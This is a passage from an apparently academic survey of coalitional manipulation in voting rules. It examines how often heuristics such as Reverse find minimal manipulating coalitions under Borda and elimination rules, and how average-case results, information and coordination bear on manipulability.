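Reverse's guarantee doesn't hold for these rules either. Davies and colleagues constructed a family of seven-candidate elections under Baldwin's rule, the smallest with 84 voters. In that election, rivals a and f start with 276 points each, b, c, d and e with 282 each, and p with 84. If 36 manipulators all vote p, a, b, c, d, e, f, then in each round a rival has the lowest score or ties with p for it.

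| Round | Lowest rival | Its score | Score of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | 276 | 300 |
| 2 | e | 234 | 252 |
| 3 | d | 192 | 204 |
| 4 | c | 150 | 156 |
| 5 | b | 108 | 108 |
| 6 | a | 60 | 60 |

Since ties go in the manipulators' favour, p survives all six rounds. (The paper's score for c in round 4 corresponds to 146, but the scores in that round must add up to 720, which requires 150.)

After two ballots, Reverse has brought all six rivals to 285 points, while p has 96. It then keeps the rivals close together, so p stays last until it has caught up with all of them. Each further ballot gives p 6 points and the rivals 2.5 on average, so catching up takes another 54 ballots. Reverse therefore needs at least 56 manipulators, although 36 are enough. This gap of 20 grows in proportion to the number of voters, even with the number of candidates fixed at seven.

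A similar problem arises under Nanson's rule. In an election with four candidates and 110 voters, rivals a, b and c start with 190, 195 and 135 points, and p with 140. If 21 manipulators vote p, c, a, b, the average score is 196.5 and b has 195, just below it. The rule eliminates b and c, and p then beats a by 66 votes to 65. Reverse instead evens out the scores of a and b, so both stay above the average, and it needs 25 manipulators. Here too, the error grows in proportion to the number of voters.

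Evening out the rivals' scores helps under Borda because p has to overtake all of them at once. Under an elimination rule, p only has to avoid elimination in each round, so leaving some rivals far behind the others can be better.

### Other tests

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the main Borda success rates. The closest is an experiment in *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules*, which compares Average Fit with the linear-programming method of Keller and colleagues. It uses coalitions half the size of the group of other voters, with at most about √m members. For each combination of sizes, it draws 20 elections from impartial culture and compares the strongest rival's final score under the two methods.

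In many of these elections, both methods kept the strongest rival's score down to the linear programme's lower limit, so both were optimal. Where the linear-programming method didn't reach the limit, it tended to do better than Average Fit for small coalitions and worse for larger ones. These results support the finding that Average Fit is often optimal, but they don't show how often either method finds a coalition of size n*.

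The paper also tests weighted votes, giving each manipulator a random weight of 1 or 2. Average Fit has no weighted version, so the paper compares the linear-programming method only with Reverse, which did worse in every election. Reverse's guarantee for weighted votes therefore leaves considerable room for improvement in practice too.

Combining Borda with another rule can also make the standard heuristics less effective. *Combining Voting Rules Together* (2012) tests a combination of plurality and Borda with 4 to 32 candidates, using uniform and urn ballots. As the elections grew, greedy methods designed for only one of the rules needed significantly more manipulators than the optimum. A version of the greedy Borda method that also accounts for the plurality count stayed close to the optimum.

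### Real ballots and untested cases

Researchers have used Reverse on real ballots to test whether a given coalition can succeed, not to find the smallest one. The software package SVVAMP, built for studying manipulation, uses the procedure of Zuckerman and colleagues as its default for Borda. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* applies this package to Netflix film ratings and ballots from American elections, with 3 to 11 candidates and at least 1,000 voters. It tests whether the voters who prefer some challenger to the current winner could elect that challenger, and reports very few undecided cases for almost all the rules it studies.

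Reverse's error rarely affects whether we can tell if the voters who prefer the challenger could manipulate the election. If Reverse needs r manipulators, then r or more can succeed and fewer than r−1 cannot, so the answer is uncertain only when exactly r−1 voters prefer the challenger. In an electorate of thousands, that will seldom happen, even if Reverse misses n* in a quarter of elections.

No one has tested how often the three heuristics find n* on real ballots, in Euclidean or Mallows elections, or in urn models with lower contagion. Largest Fit's results would probably change the most, since they already differ so much between the two models tested.

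A stronger preferred candidate could also change the results, because the coalitions would be smaller, and small coalitions seem to be harder for Average Fit. Counting ties as failures should matter less under Borda, because it is equivalent to lowering p's starting score by one point.

In 2010, Davies and colleagues left open whether similar ideas would help with other scoring rules, and no comparable tests on random elections appear to exist for those rules. Tests would be most informative for rules with uneven steps between scores, because nobody has measured how often Reverse needs many extra manipulators under such rules.

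## Do the results show that manipulation is usually easy?

Zuckerman and colleagues use Reverse to argue that manipulation is easy in typical elections. This can be true even though Reverse fails to find the smallest coalition that can elect p in about a quarter of random Borda elections, because finding the exact minimum size n* is harder than deciding whether a coalition of a given size can elect p.

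### The window of error

Under Borda, Reverse never needs more than one manipulator beyond the minimum, n*, so it can be wrong about a coalition of k members only if n* is exactly k.

According to Zuckerman and colleagues, Reverse correctly returns "no" when the coalition's total weight is at most some value x, and correctly returns "yes" when it exceeds x plus the weight of the heaviest manipulator. Reverse can err only between these two values, and the total weight will rarely fall there if it varies widely from one election to the next.

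This is consistent with a miss rate of 25 percent, because each miss is a wrong answer at only one coalition size. If n* is always between 1 and 50 and we pick k at random from these 50 sizes, Reverse is wrong in 0.25/50 = 0.5 percent of cases. But a coalition that wants to recruit as few members as possible needs the answer at k = n*, where the error rate is still 25 percent.

Zuckerman and colleagues call their argument intuitive and do not say which distributions count as "reasonable". A rigorous version would require a specific distribution and a proof that errors are rare under it. The proof of the one-extra theorem provides most of what is needed for unweighted Borda elections under impartial culture with a fixed number of candidates.

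By that proof, Reverse wrongly reports failure only if p's final score falls between the average and the highest score of a group of strong rivals. These two scores differ by at most (m−2)/2 points, so for a given k, the group's average lead over p before the manipulators vote must lie in an interval of at most that length. This lead is a sum of N independent contributions, one from each voter. Its standard deviation therefore grows with √N, and the probability that it lands in a fixed interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Since there are fewer than 2^(m−1) possible groups, Reverse's error probability shrinks at least as fast.

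With four candidates and ties counting as success, Reverse can fail only if p's final score exactly equals the rivals' average. The other voters give out 6N points, and each manipulator gives 3 points to p and 3 in total to the rivals, so this happens only if p starts with exactly 1.5(N−k) points. For a candidate picked in advance, the probability is at most about 3.6 percent with 100 voters and 0.36 percent with 10,000.

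The argument is much weaker for small electorates with many candidates. If ties count as success, reversing the other voters' ballots and moving p to the top always works, so n* is at most N. With three other voters, n* is therefore 1, 2 or 3 unless p is already winning. Reverse's error rate, averaged over these three sizes, is then a third of its miss rate, which need not be small. Betzler and colleagues proved hardness for exactly such elections. The window argument works best with few candidates and many voters, but an efficient exact method already exists for those elections if the votes are unweighted.

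Manipulation with weighted votes is hard even with three candidates, and the window widens in proportion to the heaviest manipulator's weight. The calculation still works if this weight is much smaller than √N, but heavier weights can make the window wide enough to matter. This fits the hardness proof, which relies on Partition, a problem that is easy when the numbers are small.

### Testing Reverse on deliberately hard elections

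Procaccia and Rosenschein had already tried to avoid the question of what a typical election looks like by testing a procedure on a distribution that concentrates on hard elections, hoping that one that does well there will also do well elsewhere. They call this a junta distribution, because a few powerful elections represent all the others. Such a distribution must meet five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement |
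|---|---|
| Hardness | Deciding the elections that can occur is still NP-hard. |
| Balance | Neither "yes" nor "no" is almost always the right answer. |
| Dichotomy | An election either never occurs or has at least a certain minimum probability, which may be exponentially small. |
| Symmetry | Every rival has the same chance of receiving any given score. |
| Refinement | p never wins if all manipulators cast the same ballot. |

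Procaccia and Rosenschein then constructed such a distribution. Each of the n manipulators has a random weight between 0 and 1, and W is their total weight. The preferred candidate p starts with no points, and each rival starts with a random score between (α₁−α₂)W and α₁W. This range excludes rivals that could not overtake p even if every manipulator ranked them second, and rivals that would beat p whatever the coalition did.

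They proved that Reverse rarely errs under this distribution if the number of candidates is fixed. The result covers every scoring rule that gives fewer points for last place than for second-last place, including Borda and veto. If Reverse errs, some group of d ≥ 2 rivals has total room that exceeds the points they must receive by at most α₂·d(d−1)/2. Each rival's starting score varies over a range of α₂W points, so the probability that a given group meets this condition is at most d(d−1)/(2W). The total weight W is almost always at least n/4, so this probability is at most about 2d(d−1)/n.

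Adding up these probabilities over all groups drawn from the r rivals gives a bound of r(r−1)·2^(r−1)/n. With three candidates, the bound is 4/n, or 0.4 percent for 1,000 manipulators. With ten candidates, it is 18,432/n, which is at least 1, and therefore uninformative, for coalitions of 18,432 members or fewer. The theorem is therefore useful only for very few candidates or very large coalitions, although the true error rate may be far below the bound.

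In *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas*, Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) questioned whether success on a junta distribution is evidence about other distributions. They applied the first three conditions, which Procaccia and Rosenschein had proposed for manipulation problems in general, to SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. They showed that SAT also has a distribution that meets the three conditions and on which an efficient algorithm is almost always right. If success on such a distribution carried over to others, SAT would be easy under essentially every natural distribution, which few researchers believe.

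Such a distribution is simple to build. For each input length, we choose one formula that is obviously satisfiable and one that obviously isn't, and give each a probability of almost one half. All other formulas share the remaining probability. Hard formulas can still occur, and "yes" and "no" answers are about equally common, but an algorithm that recognises only the two obvious formulas is almost always right.

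Erdélyi and colleagues stress that they are not refuting the result on voting, which uses two further conditions, but these conditions do not rule out the same trick. Take a Borda election with three candidates and a large number n of manipulators of weight one, who all rank their preferred candidate p first, raising its score from 0 to 2n. If both rivals start with 1.4n points, the manipulators can win by splitting their second places equally, but not by all casting the same ballot. If both start with 1.8n points, the manipulators cannot win. Both elections are trivial, yet a distribution that nearly always produces one or the other can meet all five conditions.

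Procaccia and Rosenschein had acknowledged that unconvincing distributions might satisfy their definition. Their theorem about the distribution they constructed still holds, and that distribution spreads the rivals' scores over the whole contested range. However, no one has proved that success on it implies success on other distributions.

### The square root of the number of voters

Whether a coalition can affect an election depends strongly on its size. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* that when the number of voters N is large, coalitions much smaller than √N can almost never change the outcome. The result holds for every scoring rule with a fixed number of candidates, if the other voters vote independently and the variance of the difference between any two candidates' points on a ballot stays above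 some positive constant.

In a Borda election with three candidates and a million voters under impartial culture, the difference between two candidates' scores has a standard deviation of about 1,400 points. Ten manipulators can change that difference by at most 20 points, so they have only about a 1 percent chance of being able to reverse the order of any given pair.

The second theorem covers coalitions much larger than √N but still a small fraction of N, and assumes that all the other voters draw their ballots from the same distribution. The outcome then depends on the candidates' expected scores. If two or more candidates share the highest expected score, the coalition can almost always elect any of them, but no one else. In the example, all three candidates have the same expected score. A coalition of 20,000 can raise p by 30,000 points relative to each rival, far more than the differences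 that chance produces.

If one candidate has the highest expected score, such a coalition almost always fails. Suppose one of the three candidates averages 0.1 points more per ballot than either of the others. With a million voters, this candidate leads by about 100,000 points, and 20,000 manipulators can reduce that lead by at most 40,000. In the Mallows model, where ballots cluster around a central ranking, the top candidate of that ranking has such an advantage under Borda unless the model reduces to impartial culture. So the common summary that coalitions larger than √N usually succeed holds only when the candidates are evenly matched.

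These theorems give an almost trivial way to decide most cases. If the coalition is much smaller than √N, we check whether p is already winning. If it is much larger, we check whether p has the highest expected score. Neither check requires constructing ballots, and Procaccia and Rosenschein see this as evidence against the existence of voting rules that are usually hard to manipulate. But a high success rate can mean only that most elections are not close enough to manipulate. Correctly answering "no" in those cases does not show that manipulation is easy when it is possible.

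The theorems do not cover coalitions of roughly √N members. Procaccia and Rosenschein believed that if scoring rules are usually hard to manipulate under some distribution, its elections would have coalitions of this size. Neither theorem applies to their junta distribution, because the differences between scores are on the same scale as the coalition's influence. But the window calculation above covers every coalition size, including √N, for unweighted Borda elections under impartial culture with a fixed number of candidates.

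In this range, the chance that a coalition can manipulate rises steadily with its size. According to *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Lirong Xia showed in 2023 that under impartial culture and many standard rules, the probability that a coalition of at most B of the N voters can manipulate is within constant factors of B/√N until it levels off.

### Recruiting from the existing voters

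So far, the manipulators have been additional voters whose only preference is that p wins. A real coalition usually consists of existing voters who prefer p to the current winner. Their honest ballots count in the original result, and some may already rank p first.

Pritchard and Wilson (2009), in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, study this version under impartial culture. They write the search for the smallest coalition as an integer programme whose variables are how many voters of each kind to recruit and which ballots they should cast. For large electorates, they simplify the programme by allowing fractions of voters, ignoring the limited supply of each kind, and considering only the runner-up b as the coalition's candidate. They also show that the most useful recruits rank b directly above the winner a.

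Let zᵢ be the number of recruits who rank b in position i and a in position i+1. If we rescale the rule so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0, the programme is to minimise z₁ + … + z₍ₘ₋₁₎ subject to two conditions:

- Σ(1 − αᵢ + αᵢ₊₁)zᵢ must be at least a's lead over b.
- Σ(1 − αᵢ)zᵢ must be at least the average candidate's score minus b's score.

The first condition ensures that b can catch up with a if the recruits move b to the top of their ballots and a to the bottom. The second ensures that b can reach the average score. Pritchard and Wilson call it remarkable that these conditions are enough to keep the other candidates from overtaking b. As the electorate grows, the probability that this programme's answer is within a fixed distance of the true minimum approaches one.

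Under Borda with the usual points, the number of recruits b needs is a's lead over b divided by m−2. A recruit who ranks b directly above a already gives b one point more than a. The new ballot gives b m−1 points more, so each recruit cuts a's lead by m−2 points. With five candidates and a lead of 300 points, b needs about 100 recruits.

The lead is typically proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so the size of the coalition is too. For 10,000 voters, the limiting formulas imply roughly these average coalition sizes.

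| Candidates | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 | 49 |
| 4 | 47 | 37 |
| 10 | 20 | 17 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the voters are therefore enough to manipulate the election on average, but only because impartial culture makes the race so close. Pritchard and Wilson also compare rules by the probability that a coalition of each size can manipulate. By this standard, plurality is worse than Borda for every number of candidates. With three or four candidates, no other scoring rule is at least as resistant as Borda at every coalition size, but with five or more, some are.

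An example with eight voters shows how much the coalition's preferences matter. Two voters rank the candidates a, c, b; two rank them a, b, c; three rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, a, b. Under Borda, a has 9 points, b has 8 and c has 7. One additional voter with the ballot b, c, a would elect b, so n* is 1 for b in the usual model. But the existing voters who prefer b to a cannot elect b by changing their ballots, because they already rank b first and a last.

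The same three voters can help c. If two of them change their ballots to c, b, a, then a and c tie with 9 points each. These two voters have to stop ranking their favourite first, and a's supporters can easily respond. If one of the voters with the ballot a, c, b moves c to last place, c drops to 8 points and a wins. Pritchard and Wilson's model, like most work on the subject, leaves out such responses.

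### What if the coalition doesn't know the ballots?

Assuming full information makes manipulation look easier than it is. The assumption is defensible in hardness proofs, because uncertainty does not remove the worst-case difficulty. Procaccia and Rosenschein cite a 2002 result by Conitzer and Sandholm about a voter who knows only the probabilities of the other ballots. If the weighted coalition problem is NP-hard for a rule under full information, then it is also NP-hard for this voter to decide whether some ballot gives p more than a stated probability of winning.

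We can see the link between the two problems by first considering only p's probability of winning. Suppose we replace each manipulator in a hard coalition problem with a voter who casts a random ballot. Then p has a positive chance of winning if and only if the coalition could have elected p. A method that could always determine whether this chance is positive could therefore also solve the original problem.

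This defence works for hardness results but not for results showing that a heuristic succeeds. Reverse may find winning ballots when given the correct scores and still produce bad ones when the scores are wrong. It needs only the candidates' total scores, not full information, but those totals have to be accurate.

Polling error can increase the number of manipulators needed by far more than the one extra that Reverse may use. Suppose four candidates compete in a Borda election with 10,000 voters under impartial culture. The difference between two candidates' scores has a standard deviation of about 180 points. If the coalition estimates this difference from a random sample of 1,000 ballots, the standard error is about 550 points, roughly three times as large. To guard against underestimating every rival's lead by two standard errors, or 1,100 points, the coalition needs 550 additional manipulators,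 because each manipulator's ballot raises p by only 2 points relative to the rivals' average.

Uncertainty does not always make the calculation difficult. Procaccia and Rosenschein describe a method for a single manipulator who can simulate the other voters' ballots. The manipulator tries every possible ballot and, with n voters, simulates n³ elections for each, so 100 voters and four candidates require 24 ballots and 24 million simulated elections. The method is very likely to give the right answer unless p's true probability of winning is within 1/n of the stated threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of being that close is at most 2/n for each ballot. The number of ballots is manageable only when there are few candidates, and the method doesn't coordinate a coalition.

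### Coordinating different ballots

Manipulators who all rank p first may still fail to elect p if they all rank the same rival second. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, by Durand, contains an example in which the manipulators cannot divide their second-place rankings between the rivals in a way that works. First place is worth 7 points, second place 6 and third place 0. Three voters rank the candidates a, c, b, and five rank them b, a, c. Candidate a wins with 51 points against 35 for b.

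For b to win, the five voters who prefer b to a would have to stop ranking a in second place. If they all rank c second instead, c wins with 48 points. If they divide their second places between a and c, each can take at most two without overtaking b, which leaves one second place that neither can take. The five could succeed only if they could split a ballot into fractions.

With ten times as many voters of each kind, the coalition can succeed with whole ballots. Fifty voters now want to elect b, and exactly 22 or 23 of them must rank a second while the rest rank c second. If each voter independently ranks a second with a probability of 45 percent, the coalition gets one of these two numbers only about 22 percent of the time. A heuristic can instantly compute a division that works, but someone still has to assign the ballots, and the members have to follow the plan.

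Coordination is much easier when p has only one serious rival, because the manipulators can all rank p first and that rival last. Procaccia and Rosenschein report that Conitzer and Sandholm used this in 2006 to show that manipulation is easy if the coalition can only decide which of two candidates wins and the rule meets a weak monotonicity condition. This was usually the case in Conitzer and Sandholm's simulations, but these had very few manipulators and candidates relative to the number of voters.

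Durand acknowledges that critics object to the concept of coalitional manipulation because coalitions are difficult to coordinate and their members cannot make binding agreements. These obstacles are unrelated to NP-hardness and can protect an election even when the best ballots are easy to compute.

### Opportunity and difficulty

NP-hardness concerns how difficult it is to find a manipulation, while recent work on which rules resist coalitions mostly studies how often one exists. Durand's paper and *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* use the Perturbed Culture model, in which each voter adopts a common reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. The coalition may include every voter who prefers the challenger to the winner.

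Each rule studied has a critical value of θ. In a large electorate, a manipulation almost certainly exists when θ is below this value and almost certainly doesn't when θ is above it. A low critical value means that even a little agreement among the voters protects the election.

We can derive the value for Borda from averages. The reference ranking puts its top candidate, a, one point ahead of its second candidate, b. The random ballots favour neither, so a leads by θ points per voter on average. A share (1−θ)/2 of the voters prefer b to a, and on average they put b (m+1)/3 points ahead. By ranking b first and a last, they increase this to m−1 points, a gain of 2(m−2)/3. They can overcome a's lead if

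(1−θ)(m−2)/3 > θ,

which means that θ must be below (m−2)/(m+1). With five candidates, the critical value is 0.5.

The next table compares these values with the difficulty of finding an unweighted manipulation. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes.

| Rule | Finding a manipulation in the worst case | Critical θ, five candidates | Critical θ, ten candidates |
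|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | NP-hard even for one manipulator | 0 | 0 |
| Baldwin | NP-hard even for one manipulator | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Plurality | easy | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Borda | easy for one manipulator, NP-hard for two | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Veto | easy | 1 | 1 |

Worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to how well a rule resists manipulation. Under plurality, a manipulation is easy to find whenever one exists, but in this model plurality offers fewer opportunities than Borda, for which finding a coalitional manipulation is NP-hard. Finding a manipulation is also hard under instant-runoff voting, but that rule's low critical value is due to how rarely an opportunity exists. Durand shows that even slight agreement among voters usually produces a candidate with an above-average share of first places in every group of candidates that includes them. No coalition can get such a candidate eliminated.

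Real preference data support the model's ranking of these rules. Durand found that no coalition could manipulate instant-runoff voting in about 96 percent of elections in both the Netflix and the American election data. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* finds that, in the Netflix data, Borda is manipulable more often than plurality and becomes more manipulable as the number of candidates grows.

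The software used for these results could nearly always determine whether a manipulation existed. Among elections with at least five candidates, the share it could not decide was highest for Dodgson's rule, at about 5 percent, and even determining the winner under that rule is NP-hard. The elections had at most 11 candidates, and at that size NP-hardness did little to prevent a researcher with all the ballots from recognising opportunities for manipulation. A coalition, however, has to find those opportunities before the election, without those ballots.
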